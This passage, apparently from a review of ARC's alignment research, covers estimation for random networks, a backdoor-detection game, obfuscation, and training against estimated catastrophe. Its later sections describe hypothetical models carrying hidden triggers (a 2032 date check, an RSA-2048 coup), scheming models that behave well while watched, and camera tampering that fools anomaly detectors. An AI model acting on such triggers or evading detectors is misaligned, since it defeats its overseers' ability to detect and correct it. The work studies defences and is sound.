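Since the estimates change smoothly with the weights, developers can also use them for training. Wu and colleagues tested this on distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". They adjusted the student's weights to reduce a mechanistic estimate of its average error, instead of its error on a batch of samples. The teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with four hidden layers. The student learned well, but ordinary training did slightly better with the same amount of computation. Wu and colleagues suspect that the estimates become less accurate as training makes the student's weights less random.

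The same problem affects every trained network. Cumulant propagation works on a typical random network because the cumulants it leaves out are small. Training can make a few high-order cumulants important, and there are too many high-order cumulants to track them all. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since it covers networks before training. The missing inductive step would update the estimator's advice after each training step, so that the advice always identifies the cumulants that matter.

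One idea is for the advice to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. This description would be a compressed version of the weights. ARC no longer thinks this works exactly as first proposed. A model might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is practically impossible to reverse, and the useful structure might be in the scrambled result.

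ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. Here the advice consists of tables of Hermite coefficients for the whole network, which ARC believes an algorithm could learn alongside the weights. The remaining difficulty is adding up an infinite series built from these tables. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. Otherwise, ARC needs a faster method, which it was still developing in 2025.

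Another limitation is the assumption that inputs are Gaussian. Developers usually have a collection of real inputs but no formula for their distribution. Wu and colleagues list this case as a key challenge. They also don't know how to match sampling when the number of layers grows without limit, or when the width is fixed and the required error keeps shrinking.

The general conjecture is much broader than these results. Wu and colleagues point out that it implies we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategy. The results for random networks provide little evidence for this. In terms of the matching sampling principle, their weights are the random context and there is no advice, so the theorem tests only the case without advice.

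### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these algorithms. Participants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each neuron. The ranking depends on the mean squared error in the last layer. The organisers determine the true averages by running each network on a very large number of random inputs.

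*Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (both AIcrowd, 2026) give the network sizes and compute budgets for each round. If we count one multiplication and one addition per weight, each budget is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

| Round | Width | Layers | Operations per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
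| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, so a lower score is better. The rules set a minimum for this multiplier, 0.5 in Phase 1, so that inaccurate programs can't win by using very little of the budget.

The rules allow any method, including sampling. ARC said in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. But when Phase 2 opened in August, AIcrowd reported that the best Phase 1 methods had tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant propagation a better chance.

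One popular approach in Phase 1 replaced random inputs with fixed ones. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) ran every network on the same 66,048 inputs. The contest networks have no constant terms, so doubling the input doubles every activation. The program can therefore average over directions and account for the input's length separately. The fixed directions come from a Kerdock code, and averaging over them gives the exact average over all directions for any polynomial of degree five or less. A neural network is not such a polynomial, but the fixed points still cover the space more evenly than random ones.

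On the 50 public test networks, this program had a mean squared error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the organisers' sampling reference. It used 64% of the budget, partly because of a faster way to multiply matrices.

The program uses no random inputs when it runs, so it would pass ARC's rough test for a mechanistic method. But apart from an exact formula for the first layer, all its information about the network comes from running the network at the chosen points, and its estimate relies on the network behaving similarly between them. It would therefore almost certainly miss a very rare failure, as sampling would.

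*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is a participant's unofficial summary of the published methods, compiled with the help of a language model. Four teams had independently built the complete Kerdock set. One of them, Team Puffi, added a correction from a mechanistic calculation of the first few layers, which reduced its error by about 18%. The team also entered a purely mechanistic program, which had 77% less error than third-order cumulant propagation but almost eight times as much error as the Kerdock method on the same networks.

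The top entry on the public leaderboard at the end of Phase 1 had a mean squared error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, about 18 times lower than the sampling reference, but its author had not published the method. The published methods may also be unrepresentative. The forum post *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a participant who found that 864 of 1,405 submissions scored better than his own, nearly all of them without a description. We therefore can't tell whether the best entries were mechanistic.

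The size of the budget helps explain why sampling did well. In a comparison by jamesrahenry, a simple mechanistic method and ordinary sampling were about equally accurate on networks of width 256 with 32 layers when each used as much computation as 512 runs of the network. With the contest's 65,000 runs, the mean squared error of sampling would be more than 100 times lower. The mechanistic method can't use the extra computation unless it tracks more cumulants, which helps little in such deep networks. In the same comparison, mechanistic methods stayed competitive to greater depths in wider networks, as the theorem would suggest.

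Phase 2 is more favourable to them. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* reports a direct comparison on 100 public networks of the Phase 2 size. Covariance propagation, which tracks only means and covariances, had a mean squared error of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ and used 2.4% of the budget. An improved form of sampling had 2.7 times the error and used about three times as much computation.

The program in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) combines the two estimates, weighting covariance propagation 75% and sampling 25%. Because their errors were almost uncorrelated, the combination had 25% less error than covariance propagation alone.

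If the error of this kind of sampling stays inversely proportional to the number of runs, it would match the error of covariance propagation after about 10,700 runs, a sixth of the budget. The full Kerdock set is too large for Phase 2. At a width of 1,024, it has about a million points, 16 times as many as the budget allows with ordinary arithmetic. Participants can still use part of the set or combine it with other methods.

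ARC also offers prizes for the ideas that most improve its understanding of the problem. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over heavy sampling and finely tuned constants, so a program could win one of these prizes without having the best score. Phase 2 accepts submissions until 17 October 2026, and the organisers will then rank the final entries on networks that no participant has seen.

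## Backdoors and structure that an analyst cannot find

Cumulant propagation works on a typical random network because the network contains no special structure for the estimate to miss, but a network that an attacker has modified may contain such structure. The hardness results for exact verification concern proofs, so they may not apply to an analyst who tolerates occasional errors. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility through a game in which the defender has to guess correctly most of the time but doesn't have to prove anything.

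### The backdoor game

The game uses functions that take n bits and return 0 or 1. All of them come from a fixed class, such as decision trees up to a certain size. It has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution and an original function f.
2. Chance selects the trigger, a random input x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
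4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's complete description and can draw more inputs from the distribution.
5. The defender accepts the input as ordinary or rejects it as a trigger.

The defender judges a particular input because cryptographic theory shows that some planted backdoors are undetectable from the model alone. Random guessing wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

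The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original. The attacker must also choose the original function before learning the trigger, x*. Suppose every function in the class returns 1 on one special input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an original function whose special input is x*, then create the backdoored function by moving the special input somewhere else. Whether the function was original or backdoored, the defender would receive a function with a random special input, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

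### Detection with unlimited computation

If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest achievable confidence is

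max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. Detection is therefore reliable only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

To decide whether to reject a suspicious input, the defender labels random inputs with the function they received, learns a new function from these examples and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. They repeat this many times with new examples and reject the input if most predictions disagree with the function they received. Each round uses about 1/(5ε) examples, few enough that at least 80% of rounds include no input on which f and f* differ. The learned functions therefore tend to agree with f on the trigger, even if f* labeled the examples.

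With enough rounds, the chance of a wrong decision is at most about 15dε, where d is the VC dimension. If d is one million and ε is one in a billion, each round needs 200 million examples and the chance of a wrong decision is at most about 1.5%.

When ε is larger than about 1/d, the attacker can use d equally likely inputs on which the class allows every combination of answers. The attacker picks the answers at random and then reverses the answer for the trigger. The changed list is as random as the original, so the defender cannot use it to detect the backdoor.

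The optimal learning method takes exponential time. The defence also relies on a random trigger, so ARC doubts it would work against a model that chooses its own rare trigger.

### Detection can be easier than learning

Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method can win with any desired confidence when ε is small enough. Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm in each round.

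The converse is false, at least if programs can consult a shared table of random bits. With such a table, one can define functions that nobody can learn efficiently, where any two differ on about half of all inputs. An attacker then has no valid f* to choose. Even if each function may have one exception, listed openly in its description, the defender only has to check whether the suspicious input is that exception.

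Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, branching left or right until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose that trees have at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. A random input has at most a 2⁻³⁰ chance of reaching any particular leaf 30 or more steps down, so its chance of reaching any of these deep leaves is less than one in a million.

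Suppose the trigger takes a steps in the original tree and b steps in the backdoored one. The two trees also disagree on every other input that matches the trigger on the bits they read. These inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 60. Since a is almost always below 30, b is almost always above 30. The defender can run the given tree once on the given input and reject the input if the run takes 30 steps or more.

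Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses how the tree computes its answer rather than the tree's answers on other inputs. The defence is hard to extend to richer classes. For formulas made of AND and OR gates, the natural approach of looking for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs can fail. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time on random inputs. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare condition, but the defender would need a general way to find such a form.

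### Why obfuscation defeats the analyst

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. Cryptographers have a precise version of this idea called indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no polynomial-time observer can tell which one was obfuscated. As Christiano and colleagues note, cryptographers showed in 2021 how to build such an obfuscator, assuming that several well-studied problems are hard.

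Suppose two circuits always return the same answers, but one has a separate branch for a single input. Anyone can see the branch in the original design, but after obfuscation no efficient analysis can determine whether the circuit has it. This limit applies to heuristic arguments as well as to proofs, because an analyst who uses either has to work from the obfuscated circuit. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so the limit also applies to analyzing their weights.

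Christiano and colleagues use this to show that the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. If efficient indistinguishability obfuscators and one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss, even if f and f* differ on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. The problem is therefore still hard when the defender doesn't have to prove its answer and may make mistakes.

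| Class of functions | Efficiently learnable from random examples? | Efficiently defendable? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees of polynomial size, all inputs equally likely | Unknown | Yes |
| Circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth | No, if computing discrete cube roots is hard | Unknown |
| All circuits of polynomial size | No, under the assumptions above | No, under the assumptions above |

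ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) concludes that obfuscation could make the standard analysis of finished weights hopeless in the worst case. It slightly overstates what obfuscation can do, describing it as hiding everything except a program's input-output behaviour. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that this is impossible for some programs, but a weaker guarantee is enough for the theorem about circuits.

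Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise cryptographic construction. ARC argues that trained networks are nevertheless obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still cannot explain most of what the networks compute. That is a reason for caution, but the failure of current methods does not show that explaining these networks is computationally infeasible.

The theorem also concerns recognising a trigger, not estimating an average. If a backdoor affects only one of 2ⁿ equally likely inputs, an estimate of the failure probability could miss it and still be very accurate. The estimate would not be accurate for inputs sent by an attacker.

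### The no-coincidence principle

Obfuscation can hide structure, but a network might also behave in a surprising way for no reason at all. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a no-coincidence principle for mathematics, under which every apparently outrageous coincidence has a reason. The reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but the only proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

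According to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, heuristic explanations can work in the worst case only if every possible behaviour has one, so ARC needs something like this principle. In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turned the informal idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit is reversible, so the circuit only rearranges the possible strings, as a block cipher does.

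Neyman's circuits take 3n bits and return 3n bits. A circuit C has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros leads to an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with this ending. If C behaved like a random rearrangement, each would have a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output with the same ending. The probability that none does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and we would expect about a million of them to produce an output that also ends in 20 zeros. The probability that none do is roughly 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰.

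Some circuits have P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. How likely it is that others have P by chance also depends on how many circuits there are. Neyman suggests circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate performs one of 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ such circuits, which is too few for us to expect even one to have P by chance.

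Hilton makes the same comparison in general terms. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance. The principle covers only coincidences that are too unlikely to be explained this way.

### A checker for explanations

Neyman conjectures that a polynomial-time checker exists that receives a circuit and a piece of advice and meets two conditions:

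- For every circuit with P, some advice of polynomial length makes the checker accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes the checker accept.

If the checker had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean that there is always a short proof when a logic puzzle has no solution, which most computer scientists doubt. To see the connection, take a puzzle with n variables and a reversible circuit whose input consists of three n-bit blocks x, y and z. The circuit changes nothing if x solves the puzzle and reverses every bit of z otherwise. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way exactly when x is a solution. The circuit therefore has P if and only if the puzzle has no solution. (Neyman's footnote states this last step the wrong way round, but his conclusion is correct.)

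Allowing the checker to err on 1% of random circuits makes the conjecture much weaker, but some errors seem unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled bits end in n zeros, so the circuit has about a 37% chance of having P. The checker must accept every circuit of this kind that has P, and it has no apparent way to tell these circuits from the rest. The advice "the first n bits never change" must therefore be enough for the checker to accept a circuit, even though most circuits that fit this description lack P.

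An accepted explanation shows only that P would not be an outrageous coincidence. The 1% limit applies only to random circuits, so it does not protect against an attacker who builds a circuit that lacks P but passes the check.

Neyman's team rejected simpler versions of the conjecture. They first considered ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. But many deep random circuits have a constant output anyway, and a checker could just test a few inputs. As far as ARC knows, reversible circuits avoid both problems.

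There is little evidence for or against the conjecture so far. Neyman reports that small circuits with P that his team generated in one particular way had very obvious structure, but this is weak evidence about large circuits. ARC thinks the conjecture is probably unprovable even if true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. If that is right, refuting one of the stronger versions would also refute the original or the extra assumption.

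### Random neural networks as a baseline

Reversible circuits suit the conjecture because a random one gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out the conditions under which random neural networks do the same.

They follow the correlation k between a neuron's values on two different inputs as it changes from layer to layer. They write the activation function σ as a sum of Hermite polynomials with coefficients a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, as in cumulant propagation. For a very wide network, the correlation in the next layer is

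C(k) = Σⱼ aⱼ² j! kʲ / Σⱼ aⱼ² j!.

The coefficient a₀ is the average of σ over a standard Gaussian. If a₀ is not zero, even uncorrelated inputs become correlated. With ReLU, a correlation of 0 rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and approaches 1 as depth increases. A very deep random ReLU network therefore gives almost the same output for all inputs of the same length.

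Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, for non-linear activation functions, correlations vanish with depth exactly when the function's average is zero. The result requires weights that keep the size of the activations stable and inputs that are not multiples of each other. Tanh has a zero average, but ReLU and GeLU do not unless they are shifted. Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU makes its average zero, and a correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 over the next three layers and continues towards zero.

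Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new version of the conjecture that uses these zero-average networks. It replaces P with the property that no input from a chosen set makes all the outputs negative. They do not claim that this version is true.

Their analysis also relies on an approximation for wide networks. For the outputs to become almost independent as depth increases, the width may have to grow exponentially with depth, which is unrealistic for practical networks. Like the theorem on cumulant propagation, the result covers only networks with random weights. Dunbar and Aaronson suggest that if the original conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models. The concern is plausible, but training a network is very different from picking random circuits that happen to have a rare property.

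### Recording structure as training creates it

Even if short advice always exists, it may be infeasible to find. Suppose someone obfuscates a simple circuit that has P. The original circuit and the obfuscator's random bits would be good advice, because a checker could repeat the obfuscation and confirm that the result matches. But an analyst who has only the obfuscated circuit may have no efficient way to recover either.

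ARC proposes to collect the estimator's advice during training, with an algorithm that adds whatever the model learns. For example, a model might discover that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. If the advice includes this fact, the estimator can take it into account when judging the model's plans, even if no human knows it. The theorem about circuits does not rule this out, because a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger.

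For the game-playing network AlphaZero, such a record could be short. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. However, computing the weights from this description requires repeating the training. ARC suggests that the advice might also need a series of longer programs that run faster. It says it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

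Dávid Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that the plan is feasible. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he argues that an explanation with limited capacity must cover whatever could make a model dangerous without wasting space on the many irrelevant details, and that nobody knows how to do this. Paul Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer needs to choose what to explain. It now hopes to learn one explanation, about as large as the model, that covers all the model's learned structure. The estimator would handle the remaining details by using more computation.

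This reply removes the need to set priorities but makes the goal more ambitious. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano calls it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. But he thinks it is less than 50% likely that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

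### What the training record must include

ARC's "train and explain" conjecture assumes access to information that normally only a developer has, including the random seed used in training. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights still faces the full obfuscation problem.

The record must also start early enough. If an attacker copies an obfuscated program from someone else, a complete log of the attacker's work will not contain the secret key. Similarly, a company that adapts an existing model can record its own changes, but not the structure the model already had.

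Even a complete record of training may be hard to interpret. Ordinary training is a very long series of small changes to the weights, with no secret key that would explain the resulting network. Each change could be as difficult to explain as the final network. ARC has proposed a version of the backdoor game in which the defender sees all the attacker's computations, but it has not proved that the defender can win.

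ARC's estimator does not verify the advice it is given, so a developer could make a dangerous model look safe by leaving something out of the training record. An auditor could repeat the training from the recorded seed and data and check whether it produces the same weights. This would take as much computation as the original training and would work only if every step were exactly reproducible. A match would confirm that the recorded process produces the model, but not that the data are harmless.

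ARC is willing to learn about the data from samples because nature has not been optimised to fool anyone, as a model might have been. It acknowledges an exception for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data. The planted examples would be in the record, but an estimator that accepts them as ordinary facts about the world would have no basis for flagging them.

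## Training a model against an estimate of catastrophe

ARC plans to train models to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe, so that developers can remove a dangerous behaviour before anyone has seen an example of it. Several parts of this plan do not exist yet, and Dávid Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025, doubts that anyone can build them.

### Lowering a probability that nobody can sample

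The plan starts with a catastrophe detector C, which returns 1 if the output of a model M is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. ARC suggests building one from several copies of a model such as GPT-5 that investigate each output at length. This could take much longer than running M, so a developer could not afford to check every output in deployment and block the bad ones. Instead, the developer would use the detector during training, in a contest between two optimisation processes:

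min_M max_D E_{x∼D}[C(M(x))]

One process searches for an input distribution D on which M is most likely to cause a catastrophe. The other adjusts M to make a catastrophe less likely on such distributions.

Both processes require information about how the average changes when D or M changes. If catastrophes are rare, nearly every batch of samples contains none, so the measured average stays at zero and doesn't provide that information. An estimate derived from the structure of C, M and D could be above zero even if nobody had ever sampled a catastrophe.

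ARC illustrates this with three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Analyzing C would show that a catastrophe requires all three, and analyzing M and D would show that they are independent, which gives an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. Brute force would need about 10¹⁸ runs, which would take more than 30,000 years at a million runs per second. Estimating each condition's probability separately with a million runs would take only three million runs in total, but the result would be very rough, because a million runs have a 37% chance of containing no example of a given condition. With 100 million runs per condition, the typical error of the product would be about 17%.

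Developers could also tell whether training helps. A change to the weights that halves the probability of one condition halves the estimate, and developers can measure this even if every run is harmless.

Training rewards any change that lowers the estimate, including changes that make it wrong. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Training then makes each condition ten times rarer but also makes all three occur on exactly the same inputs. An estimator that still multiplied the three probabilities would report 10⁻²¹, although the true probability had risen to 10⁻⁷. Matolcsi (2025), in *Low Probability Estimation*, warns that the estimate must be very reliable to keep training from exploiting its errors. ARC hopes to prevent this by giving the estimator advice collected during training, which would have to include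 the new correlation as soon as it arose.

### A model that waits for 2032

A probability of 10⁻¹⁸ would hardly matter if it stayed that low in deployment, but a distribution shift can raise it enormously. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that checks in every run whether the year is 2032. The model behaves as its developers want unless the year is 2032, in which case it does something completely different. Before 2032, perhaps one test input in a billion would contain convincing evidence of that date, but in 2032 nearly every input would. The failure probability would rise from one in a billion to almost one without any change to the model.

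If testers change the dates on newspaper articles, a capable model might still recognise the fakes from other details that don't fit. Hilton proposes looking for a suitable distribution of inputs instead of a single suitable input. Testers don't know who will be president in 2032, so they insert a random name, and do the same for other details they can't predict. With three such details and 1,000 plausible values for each, only one article in a billion has all three right, so sampling would need about a billion runs to find it. An estimator, however, might identify three neurons that each check one detail, and a branch of the computation that leads to the bad behaviour when all three are active. Training could then remove this branch even though nobody had written a convincing article.

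A listener at Hilton's talk asked why the probability of a catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should be representative of the probability on a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that any adversarial training raises the same issue, because someone must think of plausible situations in which the model might fail. Matolcsi expects suitable distributions to be very hard to find, because testers would have to describe a distribution of realistic inputs and predict that the model might fail on it, without being able to name a single input on which it would. He still considers the general idea promising, even with much simpler estimators, because a number used only as a training signal doesn't have to be an accurate probability, though a guarantee about deployment would require one.

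### Signals too rare to register

A model could also misbehave only in response to something that testers cannot produce even by luck. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody is known to have found. Matolcsi discusses an old example of Christiano's in which a model behaves well until it reads the correct factors and then attempts a coup. The model doesn't need to have the factors in advance, because it can check them with one multiplication. Matolcsi expects people to eventually have enough computing power to find them.

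A test distribution that included a random 1,024-bit number would contain one of the factors with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Even a perfect estimate would be no higher than this, and no developer would set a threshold for acceptable risk low enough to reject the model. Training against the estimate wouldn't help. If the model could also cause a catastrophe in some other way, with a probability of, say, 10⁻¹², removing the coup would change the total probability by far less than a computer's rounding error.

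ARC answers that D need not be a distribution anyone can sample from. ARC wants it to be flexible enough to cover cases like RSA-2048, and Hilton suggests describing such distributions implicitly, for instance as all inputs whose hash is a long string of zeros. In the RSA case, we could ask how likely a catastrophe is if the input contains two primes whose product is RSA-2048. That probability is close to one, and an estimator might derive it from the weights without having the primes. But someone, or some optimisation process, would still have to come up with this condition.

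Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need more sophisticated estimation or a different tool, but he knew of no concrete solution. In his 2025 reply to Matolcsi's criticisms, Hilton said that one of the objections that worried him most was that small estimates get lost in the noise.

### Brute facts and dangerous mechanisms

To produce such estimates, ARC needs an explanation of the model that covers whatever might lead to a catastrophe. Matolcsi's greatest worry about finding one concerns facts that a network has absorbed from its training data. GPT-2 completes "Barack" with "Obama" because of American politics, not because of anything inside the network, so an explanation of the network has to accept this as a brute fact. But if it also accepts "the model behaves well when a prompt asks it to" as a brute fact, the explanation won't reveal when a model behaves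 well only because this helps it gain power later.

An explanation can also go too deep. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search for better explanations might exhaust its computing budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, and never reach the mechanism that makes the model dangerous.

Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. A language model has limited capacity, and nobody specifies which facts it should memorise and which it should derive from general rules. Training settles this by reducing prediction error. Xu hoped to find a measure of explanation quality that works in parallel with training, so that an explanation treats a fact as basic only where the model does. A deceptive model derives its good behaviour from its goals,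 so the explanation would have to include those goals.

This did not persuade Matolcsi. Ordinary training only has to produce a model that predicts well, and that model may be scheming. The search for explanations would have to uncover scheming reliably, even when doing so makes nothing simpler and doesn't affect performance, while ignoring every other detail that doesn't affect performance.

Christiano's 2026 answer, that one explanation should cover all of a model's learned structure, allows brute facts only about the data. In chess, for example, the rules and the networks' weights determine how much less often a network wins if it loses its queen. ARC once expected to accept the value of a queen as a brute fact. Christiano now wants the estimator to derive how losing the queen affects the network's results, and to be more accurate than an estimate from playing a set of games.

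He wants explanations of the data to rest on the simplest facts available. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, whereas "this model behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself.

This rule is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised, and it makes failure easier to recognise, because ARC could not blame the data for an unexplained result in chess. But ARC has so far only argued for the rule and has not applied it to a model trained on real data. Christiano says that separating facts about the data from the model's own computation still requires real work.

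### Whose probability?

It is also unclear whose information the estimate should reflect. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once. If each extreme property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts, treating the properties as independent gives a probability of eight in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. If half of the extremely unkind prompts also had the other two properties, the true probability would be one in 10,000, more than ten million times higher. This correlation comes from how people write prompts, so analyzing the weights might never reveal it.

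According to Matolcsi, ARC's position was that an estimate needs only the information the model has. The estimator should use the correlation if the weights reflect it and can ignore it otherwise. He calls this reasonable but points out that it leaves out accidental failures, since a model probably doesn't represent how often people will trigger some strange behaviour.

The standard makes more sense for a scheming model, which may well estimate how likely its signal is to appear. But the model would make this estimate while planning in a particular run, so averaging over many inputs doesn't help us find it. We would have to extract the estimate from the model, like any other belief it might hide. In more than a year at ARC, Matolcsi never worked out what the phrase "what the model knows" was supposed to mean in general.

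Christiano defines the phrase more concretely in his 2026 reply. The estimator would learn whatever facts about the environment it needs to predict the model's loss, the error that training reduces. Training shapes the model only through this loss, so Christiano expects the estimator to capture at least everything the model could have learned. If that is right, ARC wouldn't need to read the model's beliefs. The reply does not help with accidental failures, because the estimator could still miss a correlation that never affected the loss.

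### When the detector is wrong

Even a perfect estimate would only measure how often the detector, C, raises an alarm. If M is more capable than C, it may find catastrophic outputs that C labels harmless, and training M to avoid alarms would reward those outputs. ARC hopes to solve this problem with mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether an output looks good for the usual reason.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. We want to distinguish cases where the diamond is still there from cases where someone has tampered with the cameras to make it look that way. Developers would collect examples without tampering and construct an explanation of why the cameras show the diamond. In these examples, the explanation always depends on the diamond really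 being there. If the cameras later showed the diamond for some other reason, the model's activations would not fit the explanation.

In the training plan, A(x) equals 1 if the detector finds nothing wrong with M's output for an unusual reason, and 0 otherwise. Training would then minimise

E_{x∼D}[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}],

so M would gain nothing by replacing an obvious catastrophe with a hidden one. Developers would also have to make C so robust that M could fool it only through a deliberate strategy.

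Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) objects that nobody can say what counts as the usual reason for a model's behaviour. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots, and an AI guarding a diamond saves it with a swarm of its own. Nothing in the training examples resembles this, so a method that flags camera tampering might flag the honest defence as well. Matolcsi expects false alarms even when a robber brings a slightly different drill, while his colleagues expected them only in stranger cases. He adds that without an algorithm there is little definite to disagree about. The method could also miss a real betrayal, because a scheming model that behaved well in training to gain power would betray its developers for the same reason.

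ARC's proposal for avoiding false alarms relies on the fact that incomplete tampering leaves inconsistent evidence. If we remove some of an honest guard's actions, the robber may get the diamond, but every camera will then show that it is gone. If we remove some of the actions of a model that fakes two camera feeds, one feed may show the diamond and the other an empty vault. A good predictor could therefore test a plan by working out what the cameras would show if only part of it were carried out.

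Matolcsi finds this clever but sees several difficulties:

- A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ possible subsets, though an efficient search might get around this.
- If the AI hires people to fake both feeds, removing the step in which it hires them removes both fakes at once, and no inconsistency appears.
- If the robber is the one tampering with the cameras, removing half of an honest guard's countermeasures leaves one feed fake and the other genuine, which makes the guard look guilty.

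He reports that ARC acknowledged the problem of the tampering robber and had no solution.

ARC has also studied an easier version called safe distillation. Developers have a trusted but slow model T and train a fast model U to give the same answers. An anomaly is any input on which U would disagree with T, and the method has to detect it in about the time that U takes to run. The problem is well defined, but Matolcsi doubts that T helps to solve it, because the two models may work in completely different ways. For example, U could be a strong chess network and T a search through all possible continuations, and he cannot imagine matching U's activations to parts of that search.

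Some researchers have tested simpler detectors, which look for unusual internal features without first explaining the model's behaviour. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, trained detectors to flag cases that differ substantially from the training environment. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked for all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake but need improvement before they are used when the stakes are higher. Nobody has built ARC's version, and these results provide little evidence about how well it would work.

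In June 2026, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center conceded most of Matolcsi's point. He wrote that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that he could not begin to explain how it would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the problem aside until it better understands why models perform well.

### Inputs from the real world

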